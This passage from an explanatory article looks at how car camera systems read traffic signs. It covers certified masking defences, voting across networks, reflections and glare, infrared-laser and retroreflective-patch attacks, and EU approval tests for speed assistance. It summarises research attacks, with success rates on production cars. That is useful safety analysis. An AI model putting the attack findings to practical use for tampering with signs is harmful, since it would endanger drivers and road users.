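The original method needs at least 36 runs of the network for each picture. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is faster because it masks parts of the network's intermediate results instead of the picture. The first layers run only once, and each of their outputs depends on a limited part of the picture, so a sticker can corrupt only some of them. The software then applies the masks to these outputs and repeats only the remaining layers. If few layers remain, repeating them takes almost no time.

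The table gives results on ImageNet for one sticker with 2% of the pixels, all on the same graphics card.

| Version | Clean pictures correct | Certified | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.7% | 0% | 192 |
| PatchCleanser, strongest | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, middle setting | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58 |
| PatchCURE, fastest | 78.3% | 44.2% | 190 |

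The fastest version adds almost no computing time, but its certified accuracy is 17 percentage points lower than that of the strongest. PatchCURE considers even a tenfold slowdown impractical. That may be too strict for traffic signs, because a car doesn't have to check every frame. PatchCleanser reports 0.67 seconds per picture in its own tests, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 9 m. The car in the first example has the sign in usable view for three and a half seconds, which is enough for several checks if its computer is as fast as the one in the test and is running nothing else.

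### Certifying a sign that may already be altered

Engineers can run the 666-version test on a clean picture, but a sign on the road may already have been tampered with. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, proved that methods like PatchCleanser can never certify a picture whose sticker is already fooling the network. The mask that covers the sticker restores the right answer, which differs from the unmasked reading, so the answers can't all agree.

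Their own method uses combinations of up to four masks and can issue a certificate in this situation. On ImageNet pictures where a sticker had fooled the network, it returned a certified correct label in 35.1% of cases when the sticker covered 0.5% of the pixels, and in 24.8% when it covered 2%. PatchCURE certified none of these pictures. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

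A car could accept certified readings and treat other readings with more caution. But a missing certificate is weak evidence of tampering, since only 57.8% of clean pictures received one with the correct label, even when certifying against the smaller stickers. The certificate also guarantees only that the reading matches what the system would give for the unaltered sign, so if the system misreads the clean sign, the certified reading will be wrong too. Zhou and colleagues did not test the method on traffic signs.

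### Checking whether the reading fits the scene

The second family of defences checks the reading against something else the car can measure. The simplest check compares the text with the sign's shape. American stop signs have eight sides and speed-limit signs are rectangular, so an eight-sided "speed limit 45" cannot be right. This check would expose the best-known sticker attack on a stop sign, as long as a separate program measures the shape and the stickers don't fool that program too. It takes little computation, but it doesn't help when a 35 is misread as 85, because both signs have the same shape.

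PercepGuard, a system by Man and colleagues, checks whether an object's movement matches its label. As *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes it, a second network classifies the object using only the boxes around it in successive frames. If the detector's label is "pedestrian" but the boxes move like those of a car, the system raises an alarm. *Fight Fire with Fire* tested it on 147 sequences in which an attack had made the detector label cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard scored 0.78 on a scale that combines missed attacks and false alarms (1 is perfect), slightly below the 0.81 to 0.83 scored by the defence the paper proposes.

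That test did not involve traffic signs, and the method would probably help little with tape, because a 35 sign and an 85 sign on the same post produce identical boxes in every frame. The method could distinguish a stop sign from an American speed-limit sign, which is taller than it is wide, but the shape check already does that from one image. The method would be most useful for catching larger errors, such as a "stop sign" that is really part of a moving vehicle.

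False alarms are the main drawback. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on cameras that follow a moving target, lists PercepGuard's originally reported rates as 99% for detecting attacks and 5% for false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were the same for signs, a car that passed 60 signs in an hour would raise three false alarms.

A change in the reading over time is a more promising clue. McAfee's strip of tape is too small to show clearly from far away, so a car might read 35 at first and 85 from close up. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes a similar case with a stop sign. Its system, HUDSON, gives a language model the data from seven successive frames. The label was "stop sign" in the first three frames, and the attacker changed it to a speed limit from the fourth onward. HUDSON detected the contradiction and slowed down for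 a possible stop sign.

This is a single case study, and the attacker changed the label in the data instead of putting anything on a sign. If a sticker fooled the software from the first frame, there would be no earlier reading to compare with. Readings of clean signs also change, because the first images are small and blurred, so the software should react only when one confident reading replaces another. It could then keep the lower of the two speed limits until the next sign, which would delay the driver a little if the higher one was genuine.

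*AD$^2$* (2026) adds a comparison between cameras with overlapping views. This comparison can expose interference with one camera, but a sticker on the sign appears in both pictures and may cause the network to misread the sign in both.

A car can catch a false reading of 85 mph by checking it against the type of street or a stored map. GhostBusters also examines a sign's surroundings, but it was trained to detect projections. A real sign with tape on it is still where a sign should be, so the GhostBusters context network would have no basis for flagging it.

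### Several networks and a vote

The third defence runs several networks on the same picture and takes the majority answer. Engineers call this N-version voting, after an older practice of having separate teams write the same program in the hope that they would make different mistakes. If three networks are each wrong with probability p, independently of one another, the probability that at least two are wrong is

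3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 5%, this is 0.71% + 0.01%, or about 0.7%. The rate of wrong majorities is at most that, because two wrong networks form a majority only if they choose the same wrong label. If the networks always make the same errors, the vote is wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single network. Even a partial overlap removes most of the benefit. If all three fail together on 3% of signs and independently on the rest, and each is still wrong 5% of the time overall, the rate is about 3.1%.

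Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, tested the idea with three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, all trained on the same German signs. They misread 5.7%, 2.7% and 1.8% of clean images, respectively. If their errors were independent, at least two networks would be wrong on the same image only 0.3% of the time. The majority vote was wrong on 2.1% of images, seven times that rate and slightly more than EfficientNetB0 alone. Some signs in the collection are probably too dark or blurred for any of the networks to recognize.

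Gao and colleagues then altered the images with an attack that shifts each pixel's brightness by up to 3% of the full range. It picks the direction that misleads a network most and refines the result in ten steps. An attacker can't do this to a roadside sign, so the attack tests digital noise, not stickers. Gao and colleagues also tried a weighted vote that adds up the networks' probabilities, giving more weight to networks that make fewer dangerous errors, such as reading 30 as 80.

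| System | Clean images correct | Altered images correct | Dangerous errors on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3% | 46.9% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.3% | 56.8% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2% | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 61.7% | 338 |
| Weighted vote on probabilities | 98.4% | 62.2% | 48 |

The majority vote made almost three times as many dangerous errors as EfficientNetB0, although it was right more often. One likely reason is that whenever all three networks disagreed, the system used the answer from AlexNet, the least reliable of them. The weighted vote avoids this and made by far the fewest dangerous errors.

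The gain in accuracy is probably smaller than the table suggests. The study also tested a simpler weighted vote on labels alone, in which EfficientNetB0 appears to have held more than half the weight, so the result would always match EfficientNetB0's own answer. The two did have identical results on clean images. On altered images, however, the vote scored 60.7% and EfficientNetB0 alone scored 55.5%, which suggests that the two tests used different altered images. If so, EfficientNetB0 alone would have scored 60.7% on the images used in the voting test, and the better votes added only about one percentage point. The paper doesn't say which network the attack targeted.

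Running three networks takes about three times as much computing as running one of similar size, far less than 36 runs. But the vote protects the car only if a sticker fools one network and not the others, and networks trained on the same pictures tend to rely on the same features. Tape that makes a 3 look like an 8 changes a feature that any network needs to read the number. An attacker can also design a sticker to defeat the vote. The search for a sticker already averages its penalty over many views of the sign, and averaging it over several networks too favours stickers that work on all of them.

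Suppose a sticker fools the network it was designed for and has an independent probability t of producing the same wrong label in each of the other two networks. The majority is then wrong with probability 1 − (1 − t)². With t = 6.7%, the share of attacks that worked on the production cars in the rooftop tests, the vote fails in 13% of cases. With t = 64%, the lowest rate for the newer stop-sign posters on unfamiliar detectors in good conditions, it fails in 87%. Voting therefore protects well against the older attacks but poorly against those that transfer well. Networks trained on different data, or a camera combined with another sensor, should make the same errors less often.

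### Attacks designed with the defence in view

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against an attack whose designer knew about the defence. In the clearest example, a version of FlyTrap built with consistency checks in mind reduced PercepGuard's detection rate from the reported 99% to 2.8%. That is below PercepGuard's normal false-alarm rate of 5%, so an alarm would no longer have indicated an attack.

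*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes another attack, which gave PercepGuard almost nothing to detect because it shifted the boxes around objects only slightly and did not make objects appear, disappear or change type. PercepGuard flagged four of 400 attack scenes. Neither study used traffic signs, but the same weakness would affect any check of this kind, because an attacker can choose a wrong reading that fits the scene. For example, a 35 speed limit changed to 45 would pass a check of shape, movement and surroundings, while one changed to 85 might fail.

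Of the three, only certified masking needs no such test, provided the sticker is no larger than the engineers assumed, because the proof covers every sticker within that limit. Saxena and colleagues designed their stickers to fool the network without the defence, so the 85.7% in their table is not a result against an adapted attack. The best possible attacker would leave the accuracy on their test images between 60.0% and 85.7%. Gao and colleagues do not report an attack designed against the vote as a whole.

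None of the masking and voting studies reports a test in a production car or names a car that uses its method. Some cars may still have such defences, because carmakers publish little about their software. The closest documented behaviour is that of the Mobileye 630, the add-on camera that rejected speed signs projected as triangles and stars. It may have compared the outline with the number, or its detector may have searched only for round signs. Neither approach would have detected McAfee's tape, which left the sign's outline unchanged.

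## Reflections and light on signs

Light can mislead a camera even when nobody has altered the sign. A glass wall can reflect a sign from somewhere else into the camera's view, and low sun or a street lamp can hide the digits on a sign. An attacker can also light up part of a sign so that the camera misreads it while people see nothing unusual.

### Signs in glass walls

A flat mirror shows an object as far behind its surface as the object is in front of it. A sign 20 m in front of a glass wall therefore appears 20 m behind the wall, at its true size and height but with left and right reversed.

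Suppose a one-way street ends at a T-junction opposite a glass office building. The no-entry signs at the end of the street face the junction to stop drivers from turning in. A driver leaving the street in the permitted direction sees the backs of these signs, but also sees their faces reflected in the glass ahead. Because a no-entry sign is symmetric, its reflection looks like a real one facing the driver.

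A glass wall parallel to the road causes less trouble. It adds a reversed copy of signs that already face the driver, so an "08" appears beside a real 80.

Most reflected speed-limit signs can be recognised because no road has a limit of "08" and the 5 in a reversed 50 is back to front. Software can classify both the picture and a flipped copy, and reject the sign if the flipped copy gives the clearer reading. It should not rely on the classifier alone to reject an "08", since the Mobileye 630 displayed an 88 as 80. Engineers often enlarge a training set by flipping pictures left to right, which teaches a network to accept reversed signs. The flip test does not help with no-entry signs or give-way triangles, which look the same either way round. A reversed "turn left" arrow is worse, because it looks like a valid "turn right" sign.

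The motion and size checks that expose lorry discs and large logos do not work here. The reflection of a fixed sign in a fixed wall stays in one place, so it grows as a real sign there would, and the size calculation gives the correct width. With the 1,200-pixel lens of the earlier examples, a 0.6 m sign reaches a width of 24 pixels when it appears 30 m away. The car is then 10 m from the glass and already in the junction, which is late for a no-entry warning. The sharper lens, which shows the same sign 10 pixels wide at 200 m, would show it 24 pixels wide when the car was still 63 m from the glass.

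A better clue is how fast the sign grows in the camera image compared with what surrounds it. If the car is 30 m from the glass and travelling at 50 km/h, the window frames grow by 30% in half a second, while the reflected sign, which seems to be 50 m away, grows by only 16%. A sign that grows more slowly than the frame around it must be behind an opening or in a mirror, and a map with building outlines can usually show which. In this example, the sign's apparent position on the map would be 20 m inside the office building. The map is less useful if the real sign stands only 2 m from the glass, because satellite positioning can be wrong by more than that.

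Lidar may place a reflected sign in the same false position as the camera does, because a laser pulse can bounce off the glass to the sign and return by the same route. If part of the pulse also comes straight back from the pane, the software gets two distances in one direction, which is evidence of glass.

A sign's reflection in glass is often faint. A single uncoated pane reflects about 8% of the light that hits it head-on, so by day the room behind the glass shows through the reflected sign. At night, light from the headlamps reflects off the glass on the way to the sign and again on the way back, which leaves 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.6%. A mirrored facade that reflects 30% would leave 9%, so buildings with coated glass are more likely to cause errors.

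Reflections in moving or curved mirrors are easier to detect. If a lorry with a flat, polished rear drives at speed u, the reflection of a fixed sign moves forward at 2u. A car following at the lorry's speed would see the reflection move away, whereas a real sign ahead would get closer. The convex mirrors at blind junctions make the reflected sign so small that it fails the size check.

All this follows from geometry rather than from recorded cases, so it shows that the error is possible but not that it is common. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* lists about 30 conditions that can impair recognition but does not include signs reflected in glass.

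### Sun, street lamps and headlamps

Honda warns that its system may misread a real sign, recognise it late or miss it when light interferes with the view. Examples include driving into low sun, strong light reflected onto the road, a street lamp reflected on the face of the sign, and sudden changes of brightness at tunnel entrances. Honda's page does not give error rates.

Low sun makes signs hard to read because the camera uses one exposure for the whole picture. When the sun is behind a sign, the sky is very bright and the sign's face is in shadow. An exposure short enough for the sky makes the digits almost black, while a longer one makes the sky's glare spread over the edge of the sign. A street lamp causes a bright patch that can cover part of a digit.

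At night, a car's camera relies on retroreflection, in which tiny glass beads or prisms in the sign's surface send headlamp light back towards the lamps. The camera sits close enough to the lamps to receive much of this light. If it is 0.6 m above them, the angle between the camera and the lamps, as seen from the sign, is 0.7 degrees at 50 m and 3.4 degrees at 10 m. The sign returns less light at larger angles, so its brightness from retroreflection does not simply keep increasing as the car approaches. The dependence on headlamp light also explains Honda's warnings about dirty, badly adjusted or switched-off headlamps.

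For *GLARE* (2022), Gray, Moraes and colleagues collected 2,157 pictures of signs in sun glare to test modern detectors. They started with about 40 hours of dashcam video from the Orlando area and kept the 18 minutes that showed both glare and signs. They trained seven detectors on different sets of pictures and tested all of them on signs in glare. The scores are average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, with strict requirements for placing the box around the sign.

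| Training pictures | Average score | Range across the seven detectors |
|---|---|---|
| An older US collection without sun glare | 19.4 | 10.0 to 31.2 |
| Glare pictures only | 39.6 | 34.6 to 45.2 |
| Both | 45.3 | 41.1 to 49.8 |

The paper gives the last average as 42.3, but its individual results average 45.3.

Training on glare clearly helped, but these figures do not measure how much harm glare does, because no detector was tested on glare-free pictures. The 20-point gap also includes the effects of every other difference between the two collections, such as cameras and locations. About half of the sign types appear in only one glare video, so their training and test pictures came from the same drive, which favours the detectors trained on glare.

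The pictures may also be easier than the name suggests. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-image collections, found that the glare is mostly in the sky and not on the signs. It also found that many pictures contain several signs but only one label. Detectors lose points for correctly finding the unlabelled signs, which lowers all the scores.

Comparing results with and without the disturbance would be more informative. Gray and colleagues cite such a comparison for other bad conditions, which reduced average precision by 29% when simulated. However, simulated effects may not match real sun, and the European approval test excludes blinding sun.

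Training a detector on images with glare can teach it to find a dark or washed-out sign, but it cannot restore digits that the camera did not record. If something hides the sun for a moment during the approach, that one clear view may be enough for the car to read the sign and store it. On a straight road into a setting sun, the glare may last the whole approach, and the car then has to rely on the map.

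### Infrared light that only the camera sees

Camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it to keep colours natural, but some cars use cameras without one because the extra light helps at night. Manufacturers rarely publish whether their cameras have the filter. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, believe that the Tesla Model 3's cameras do not.

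Researchers shone an infrared laser at stop signs and speed limit signs. The signs looked normal to people, but a camera without an infrared filter recorded a purple, magenta or orange spot on them. A search program chose the spot's position, size and strength to lower the model's confidence in the correct sign. Because the laser points at the sign, the attacker does not have to track a moving camera, as in attacks that shine light directly into the lens.

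In the laboratory, the optimised spots made every model misread the sign in every trial. Randomly placed spots worked in only 0% to 20% of trials on a stop sign, but in 10% to 100% on a speed limit sign, depending on the model. Some models therefore misread a white sign with a bright spot almost anywhere on it, which makes Honda's warning about street lamps more plausible.

In the outdoor driving test, a car with the camera approached each sign from 12 m away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h. The models misread the speed limit sign in at least 99% of frames and the stop sign in at least 80%. The driving test reused the set-up from the outdoor tests at fixed positions, where the laser was 3 m from the sign at night and 1.5 m by day. In a separate test with a speed limit sign and one model, the laser also worked 25 m from the sign.

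These results come from research models and separate cameras, not from a production car's own sign recognition. The researchers removed a filter from one of the two automotive cameras. The test distances were also short. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop even if it brakes at 7 m/s², so it would have to recognise the stop sign before reaching the point where the driving test started.

The attack on stop signs also depended heavily on the model and the position. Spots designed for one classifier failed completely on two others. One detector missed the stop sign in every trial at 6 m, the distance the spot was designed for, but in none at 4, 5 or 7 m. A car that combines readings as it approaches would probably detect that sign. The attack on the speed limit sign worked on every model and at every distance in these two tests.

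Sunlight gives some protection because it drowns out the spot. The daytime tests took place at about 980 lux, far dimmer than a sunny day, and Sato and colleagues do not expect the attack to work in strong sunshine without a more dangerous laser. Headlamps protect a sign much less. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports that European rules limit headlamp light to about 22 lux at a height of 2 m and a distance of 9 m. It also reports average success rates above 90% for its own infrared attacks on signs at almost all the camera positions tested.

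A newer attack replaces the laser with an arm of infrared lights mounted at the sign, which spins so fast that the lights merge into a pattern. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, tested it on two signs with 12 models at up to 20 m and report high success rates. The attacker can remotely switch the pattern on for a particular car and change it. But the camera records the whole pattern only if its exposure lasts at least one full turn of the arm. Cameras use short exposures in bright light, so the attack is limited to dusk, dawn and night.

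### Filters and detectors for infrared light

An infrared filter in front of the sensor blocks both attacks, and Kühr and colleagues propose it as a defence. Some manufacturers leave the filter out because night vision is better without it. A car with several cameras could avoid this trade-off by using a filtered camera to read signs and an unfiltered one to detect people. Comparing the two pictures could also reveal an infrared spot, because it appears only in the unfiltered one.

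For cars without a filter, Sato and colleagues built a detector that checks for laser speckle. Speckle is a fine grain of bright and dark points that forms when a laser hits a rough surface, such as a sign, and the reflected waves interfere. The detector first finds areas with the false colours that infrared light produces in the car's camera. It then checks those areas for speckle and raises an alarm if speckle covers more than 1% of the area.

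They tested it on 75 clean and 75 attacked pictures by day, and the same number at night.

| Light | Attacks detected | False alarms on clean signs |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 96% (72 of 75) | 2.7% (2 of 75) |
| Night | 92% (69 of 75) | 6.7% (5 of 75) |

At that rate, a car that passed 60 signs in an hour at night would raise four false alarms, and it would almost certainly encounter no lasers. The detector's colour ranges are also based on the camera and attack used in the test, so it would need new settings for another camera. It would probably miss the spinning display, whose ordinary infrared lights do not produce speckle. To detect that display, Kühr and colleagues propose software that looks for the unusual colours it causes in a particular sensor.

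In one test against the laser, PatchCleanser, the masking method with a mathematical guarantee, certified a wrong label for 54% of the attacked signs on average, and for 13% of the clean ones. The guarantee did not cover the attack because the method assumed a sticker smaller than the laser spot. The errors on clean signs occur because the masks can hide the digits.

An infrared filter does not stop attacks that use ink people cannot see until ultraviolet light makes it glow. The glow is visible light, so it passes through the filter, but a driver can see it too. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which describes this attack, reports success rates of at least 96.7% against five common defences. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) proposes software to counter visible patches of light projected onto a real sign. The software combines several views to repair the picture before classifying it,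 which improved the accuracy of three models by an average of 54.8%.

### Patches that shine in headlamps

*Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the approaching car's headlamps, so the attacker needs no lamp. The researchers stuck retroreflective patches on signs, matching each patch to the colour beneath it, such as white on white. The patches are hard to notice by day, but at night they reflect the headlamps' light back to the car, and its camera records bright marks.

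In a survey, 50 people rated how unnatural the signs looked on a five-point scale. The patched signs scored 2.04, compared with 1.81 for unaltered signs and at least 3.69 for earlier adversarial stickers. The attack does not need complete darkness. Against the stop sign, it worked in 86% of pictures taken about 20 minutes before sunset and in all those taken ten minutes later.

The team then drove towards a patched stop sign and a patched 65 mph sign from 50 m away, five times at each speed, and ran two research models on the video. Both models failed on the 65 mph sign in at least 96% of frames at every distance and speed. They failed less often on the stop sign, and the table shows the share of frames in which they missed or misread it.

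| Distance to the stop sign | Detector, 5 km/h | Detector, 25 km/h | Classifier, 5 km/h | Classifier, 25 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–50 m | 100% | 100% | 94.9% | 89.0% |
| 35–40 m | 94.7% | 100% | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| 25–30 m | 76.4% | 100% | 70.1% | 95.6% |
| 15–20 m | 61.7% | 44.5% | 55.6% | 28.0% |

The patch has less effect when the car is close to the sign, because less of the headlamps' light reaches the patch and returns to the camera. A car would therefore often recognise the stop sign, but only from 15 to 20 m away. That is enough distance to brake gently from 25 km/h, which takes 8 m at 3 m/s², but a car travelling at 50 km/h would have to make an emergency stop.

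The most important result comes from tests of two production cars, a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note. Each car drove past a Japanese 30 km/h sign 20 times with the patch and 20 times without it, starting 50 m away at 5 km/h.

| Car | Missed without the patch | Missed with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 1 of 20 (5%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Nissan e-Note | 2 of 20 (10%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

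In the examples shown, the Toyota kept displaying the old limit of 50 and the Nissan displayed 60. With 20 runs, the Toyota's true miss rate could be between about 36% and 81%, but chance cannot explain the difference between 1 miss and 12 misses.

On the rooftop, by contrast, none of the printed attacks that Wang and colleagues tried hid a speed limit sign from a production car. The slow speed should have made the new attack harder too, because the cars had 36 seconds to get one good view. Tsuruoka and colleagues think it succeeded because the patch reflects light back to the car throughout the approach, so the camera gets few clean readings to store. The results with random laser spots suggest a simpler explanation, which is that many models fail when a white sign has any bright mark on it. Testing the same two cars with a randomly placed patch would have helped to show which explanation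 is right. In simulation, randomly placed patches fooled the models in at most 24% of cases, so position seems to matter.

The same patch on the same car sometimes worked and sometimes did not, which was not the case with the rooftop attacks. Small differences in the car's path or the light apparently determine the outcome, and three runs would have been too few to measure this variation.

### Crossed filters and maps

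Tsuruoka and colleagues propose blocking the patch's reflection with two polarising filters, which pass only light that vibrates in one direction. One filter covers the headlamp and the other, turned by 90 degrees, covers the camera. The patch reflects the light without changing its direction of vibration, so the camera's filter blocks it. A matt surface mixes the directions, so some of its light reaches the camera.

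With the filters in place, both models again recognized the stop sign every time. The detector also recognized the 65 mph sign in every case, and the classifier did so in 75%. Clean signs remained readable. The team ran all these tests at 15 m with research models, and did not try to design a patch that would work despite the filters.

The filters would also darken the road. Even a perfect polarising filter absorbs half of ordinary light, so the driver would lose half the headlamps' brightness. The camera's filter would halve what is left, so a matt object would appear a quarter as bright in the picture. The road sign is also retroreflective, so the filters should block much of the light that makes it readable from far away. A test at 50 or 100 m would show whether the car still recognised clean signs early enough.

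A map is probably the more practical defence, although Tsuruoka and colleagues reject it because maps are expensive, go out of date and lack temporary signs. Those objections matter less for a permanent 30 km/h sign, which a map can store. If the camera misses the sign, as in the Toyota, the car can use the limit from the map. If the camera reads 60, as in the Nissan, the car can keep the lower of the two limits. A map company that collects readings from many cars could also detect the patch, because those cars would read the sign correctly by day and miss it at night.

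## What European approval tests and road tests measure

A carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union only after an approval authority has accepted its ISA. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which has applied since July 2022, sets out the tests. They check whether the car displays the right limit after passing a real sign, and for how much of a long drive the displayed limit is correct. No test includes a false sign that the car has to ignore. A 2023 amendment did not change the test procedures.

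The law also sets the warning times, which match those of Mobileye's product. A sound must follow after six seconds if the car is slightly over the limit, and after three if it is at least 30% over. A false limit far below the true one therefore triggers the sound sooner. If a car doing 130 km/h misreads the 90 disc on a lorry as the limit, it is 44% over that limit, so the driver hears the sound after three seconds.

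A car that limits its own speed instead of warning the driver may brake at up to 3 m/s². In the French overtaking example, braking that hard would slow the car from 130 to 90 km/h in 3.7 seconds. The car would gain 21 m on the lorry and end up alongside it, about 6 m past its rear end. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch it off until the car is next started.

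### Single signs on a clear road

The first test uses at least three numeric speed-limit signs, both ordinary and electronic. A technical service, the organisation that carries out approval tests, chooses and places the signs. The car drives past each sign in the middle of its lane, faster than the sign allows, and must display the number no later than two seconds after passing it. In two seconds, a car travels 28 m at 50 km/h and 72 m at 130 km/h.

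A second test covers signs that change the limit without stating a new number, such as the sign at the start of a town or motorway. According to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), mapmakers estimate that such signs set 60% of Europe's speed limits. This test must also include at least three signs. For all other signs in the official catalogue, the manufacturer only has to provide documents.

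In the first test, the car's map must not contain the signs, and on a public road the signs must also differ from those that normally stand there. This checks that ISA recognises temporary limits at roadworks, and a car that relied only on its map would fail. The requirement is sensible, but to pass, a system must accept a number that its map does not list, as a car also does when it misreads a disc on a lorry. Without a matching test for false signs, a manufacturer could pass by making the system too ready to accept anything round with a number in it.

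The test conditions are otherwise easy. The signs have the standard size and position, nothing covers them, and the car has a clear view of each for at least one second. There is no blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. The signs also have no significant damage, which under the regulation includes vandalism, so the tests do not cover signs altered with tape or stickers.

The testers must also avoid showing the camera several signs at once. The test therefore doesn't check whether the car can tell the main road's limit from the exit's, or ignore the two discs on the back of a French lorry.

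If something blocks the camera, ISA normally has to show a failure warning, but a further exemption covers temporary causes such as glare from low sun. A car driving into the sunset may therefore miss a sign without warning the driver that glare has blocked its camera.

### The 400 km drive

The third test takes place in traffic, on a route of 400 km. The score is

distance accuracy = (distance with the correct limit) / (distance counted) × 100%

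A car passes if it scores at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each of three types of road: urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways and similar fast roads. Testers must drive at least a quarter of the route on each type, and at least 15% of the distance in the dark. They can stop after 300 km if the score has settled.

On a 400 km route, the overall threshold of 90% allows 40 km of wrong limits, and the errors can be concentrated where limits change most often. Suppose the route has 100 km in towns, 100 km on country roads and 200 km on motorways. A car that displays the right limit on all of the motorway part and on 80 km of each of the other two scores exactly 90%, so it passes even though it is wrong on a fifth of the distance in towns and on country roads.

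The drive could reveal that a car misreads lorry discs, but only if the car passes enough lorries. Under the earlier traffic assumptions, a car overtakes 80 lorries an hour on a motorway. The minimum motorway distance of 100 km takes 46 minutes at 130 km/h, so the car passes about 62 lorries. If it misreads the disc on 1% of them, it has a 54% chance of finishing the motorway part without an error.

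How many discs a car meets on lorries also depends on the test country. The manufacturer, the technical service and the approval authority agree on the route, which can be on public roads almost anywhere in the EU. Ordinary lorries in Spain carry no disc, so a car tested there would meet discs mostly on foreign lorries. The regulation forbids an "extreme route choice", but a normal Spanish motorway would hardly count as one.

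The manufacturer must also submit documents showing that its system works throughout the EU. The documents must identify "challenging situations" in the member states and explain how the system meets the requirements in those situations. French and Italian lorry discs seem to belong on that list, and the technical service could ask about them. But the regulation does not name them, and a written analysis is weaker evidence than a test.

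### What drops out of the count

The testers do not count a sign, or the stretch of road it governs, if a tree or parked vehicle partly hides the sign, if it stands at the wrong angle, or if its position would confuse a driver new to the road. They also do not count a sign and its stretch of road if the sign's meaning is ambiguous, for instance because it is unclear which vehicles or lanes it covers. This could apply to an exit sign beside the motorway or a limit meant only for lorries, if the technical service agrees that the sign is ambiguous.

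These exclusions are fair to manufacturers, because a camera can't read a sign hidden behind a tree, but they remove some of the situations in which cars are most likely to apply a sign wrongly. In its 2020 response to a draft of the regulation, ETSC warned that a car could therefore be significantly less accurate on real roads than in the approval test.

An excluded stretch can still be counted, but only if the car gets it right and the manufacturer asks for it to be included. According to the regulation, this rewards systems that combine a camera, satellite positioning and a map, which are the most reliable option.

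An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 40 km of the route have doubtful signs, and the car is right on 20 km of those and on 325 km of the other 360.

| What the testers count | Correct distance | Distance counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole route | 345 km | 400 km | 86.3% |
| Only stretches with clear signs | 325 km | 360 km | 90.3% |
| Clear signs, plus doubtful ones the car got right | 345 km | 380 km | 90.8% |

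The car's driver sees the right limit on 86% of the road, yet the car passes.

Under one clause, testers may leave out a false detection caused by a stationary road sign that did not apply to the car but looked "very realistic or life-like". A picture of a stop sign or speed limit on a billboard would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a restaurant logo would, because it isn't a road sign. A disc on a moving lorry isn't stationary, so misreading it should count against the car. If the lorry is parked, the manufacturer could argue that the clause applies.

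The clause implies that the drafters knew false detections would occur during the drive. They chose to excuse the most convincing ones instead of testing for them. This exemption makes sense for a sign that would also fool a driver, but less so for a speed limit in an advertisement, which a person immediately recognizes as part of a picture.

### Counting changes of limit

A distance score gives little weight to brief errors. The 2020 draft therefore also had an event-based requirement, based on the share of signs the car handled correctly. ETSC asked for this threshold to be 99% for signs that show a number and 95% for other signs, and for the distance threshold to be 95%. The final regulation has no event-based requirement and sets the distance threshold at 90%.

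Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles and rates them for insurers, revived the idea in 2026. Its engineers drove three cars just over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km) in more than three weeks. They defined an event as a point where the speed limit changes, and a car passed if it then displayed the new limit. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, they ignored delays of up to two seconds, the same margin as in the EU sign tests. The scores for the Tesla come from Auto Express's *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

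| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The MG got about one change in four wrong, and the BMW got one in ten wrong. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90% by event. Only the BMW would have reached that, and none of the three cars would have met the 95% that ETSC wanted.

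The two columns also give a rough idea of how long the errors lasted. The MG was wrong after 25.7% of limit changes but on only 8.7% of the distance, so the average error covered about a third of the average stretch between changes. For the BMW, the figure is about a sixth. Either the errors occurred mostly where each limit covers a short distance, as in towns, or the cars often corrected themselves before the next change.

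Late readings probably explain part of the gap. A car that updates its display five seconds after passing a sign fails the event, although at 60 mph (97 km/h) it has shown the wrong limit for only 134 m. The event score counts this the same as a limit that stays wrong for 10 km.

Neither score measures how far the displayed limit is from the actual one. Al-Ani said the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph, while the BMW's errors were much larger. The car with the best scores could therefore make the more alarming mistakes, especially if cruise control followed them.

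The comparison between the two measures is sound because both come from the same cars on the same drives. But the results do not prove that the MG would pass EU approval on those roads, or that it would do as badly elsewhere. Thatcham drove in Britain, but approval drives must take place in the EU, and the regulation's catalogue contains only the signs of EU member states. A manufacturer may have put less work into British signs. Three cars are also too few to show much about the whole market, although Thatcham told Autocar that their systems represent 10% of those in new cars.

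Al-Ani also said the Tesla had trouble with LED signs and with country roads where its map was weaker. LEDs flicker too fast for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure can record them while they are dark. The EU's catalogue requires electronic signs to refresh at least 1,000 times a second so that cameras record them properly. A slower flicker on British signs could explain the Tesla's trouble with LED signs, but Thatcham has not given a cause.

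### Limits that do not exist

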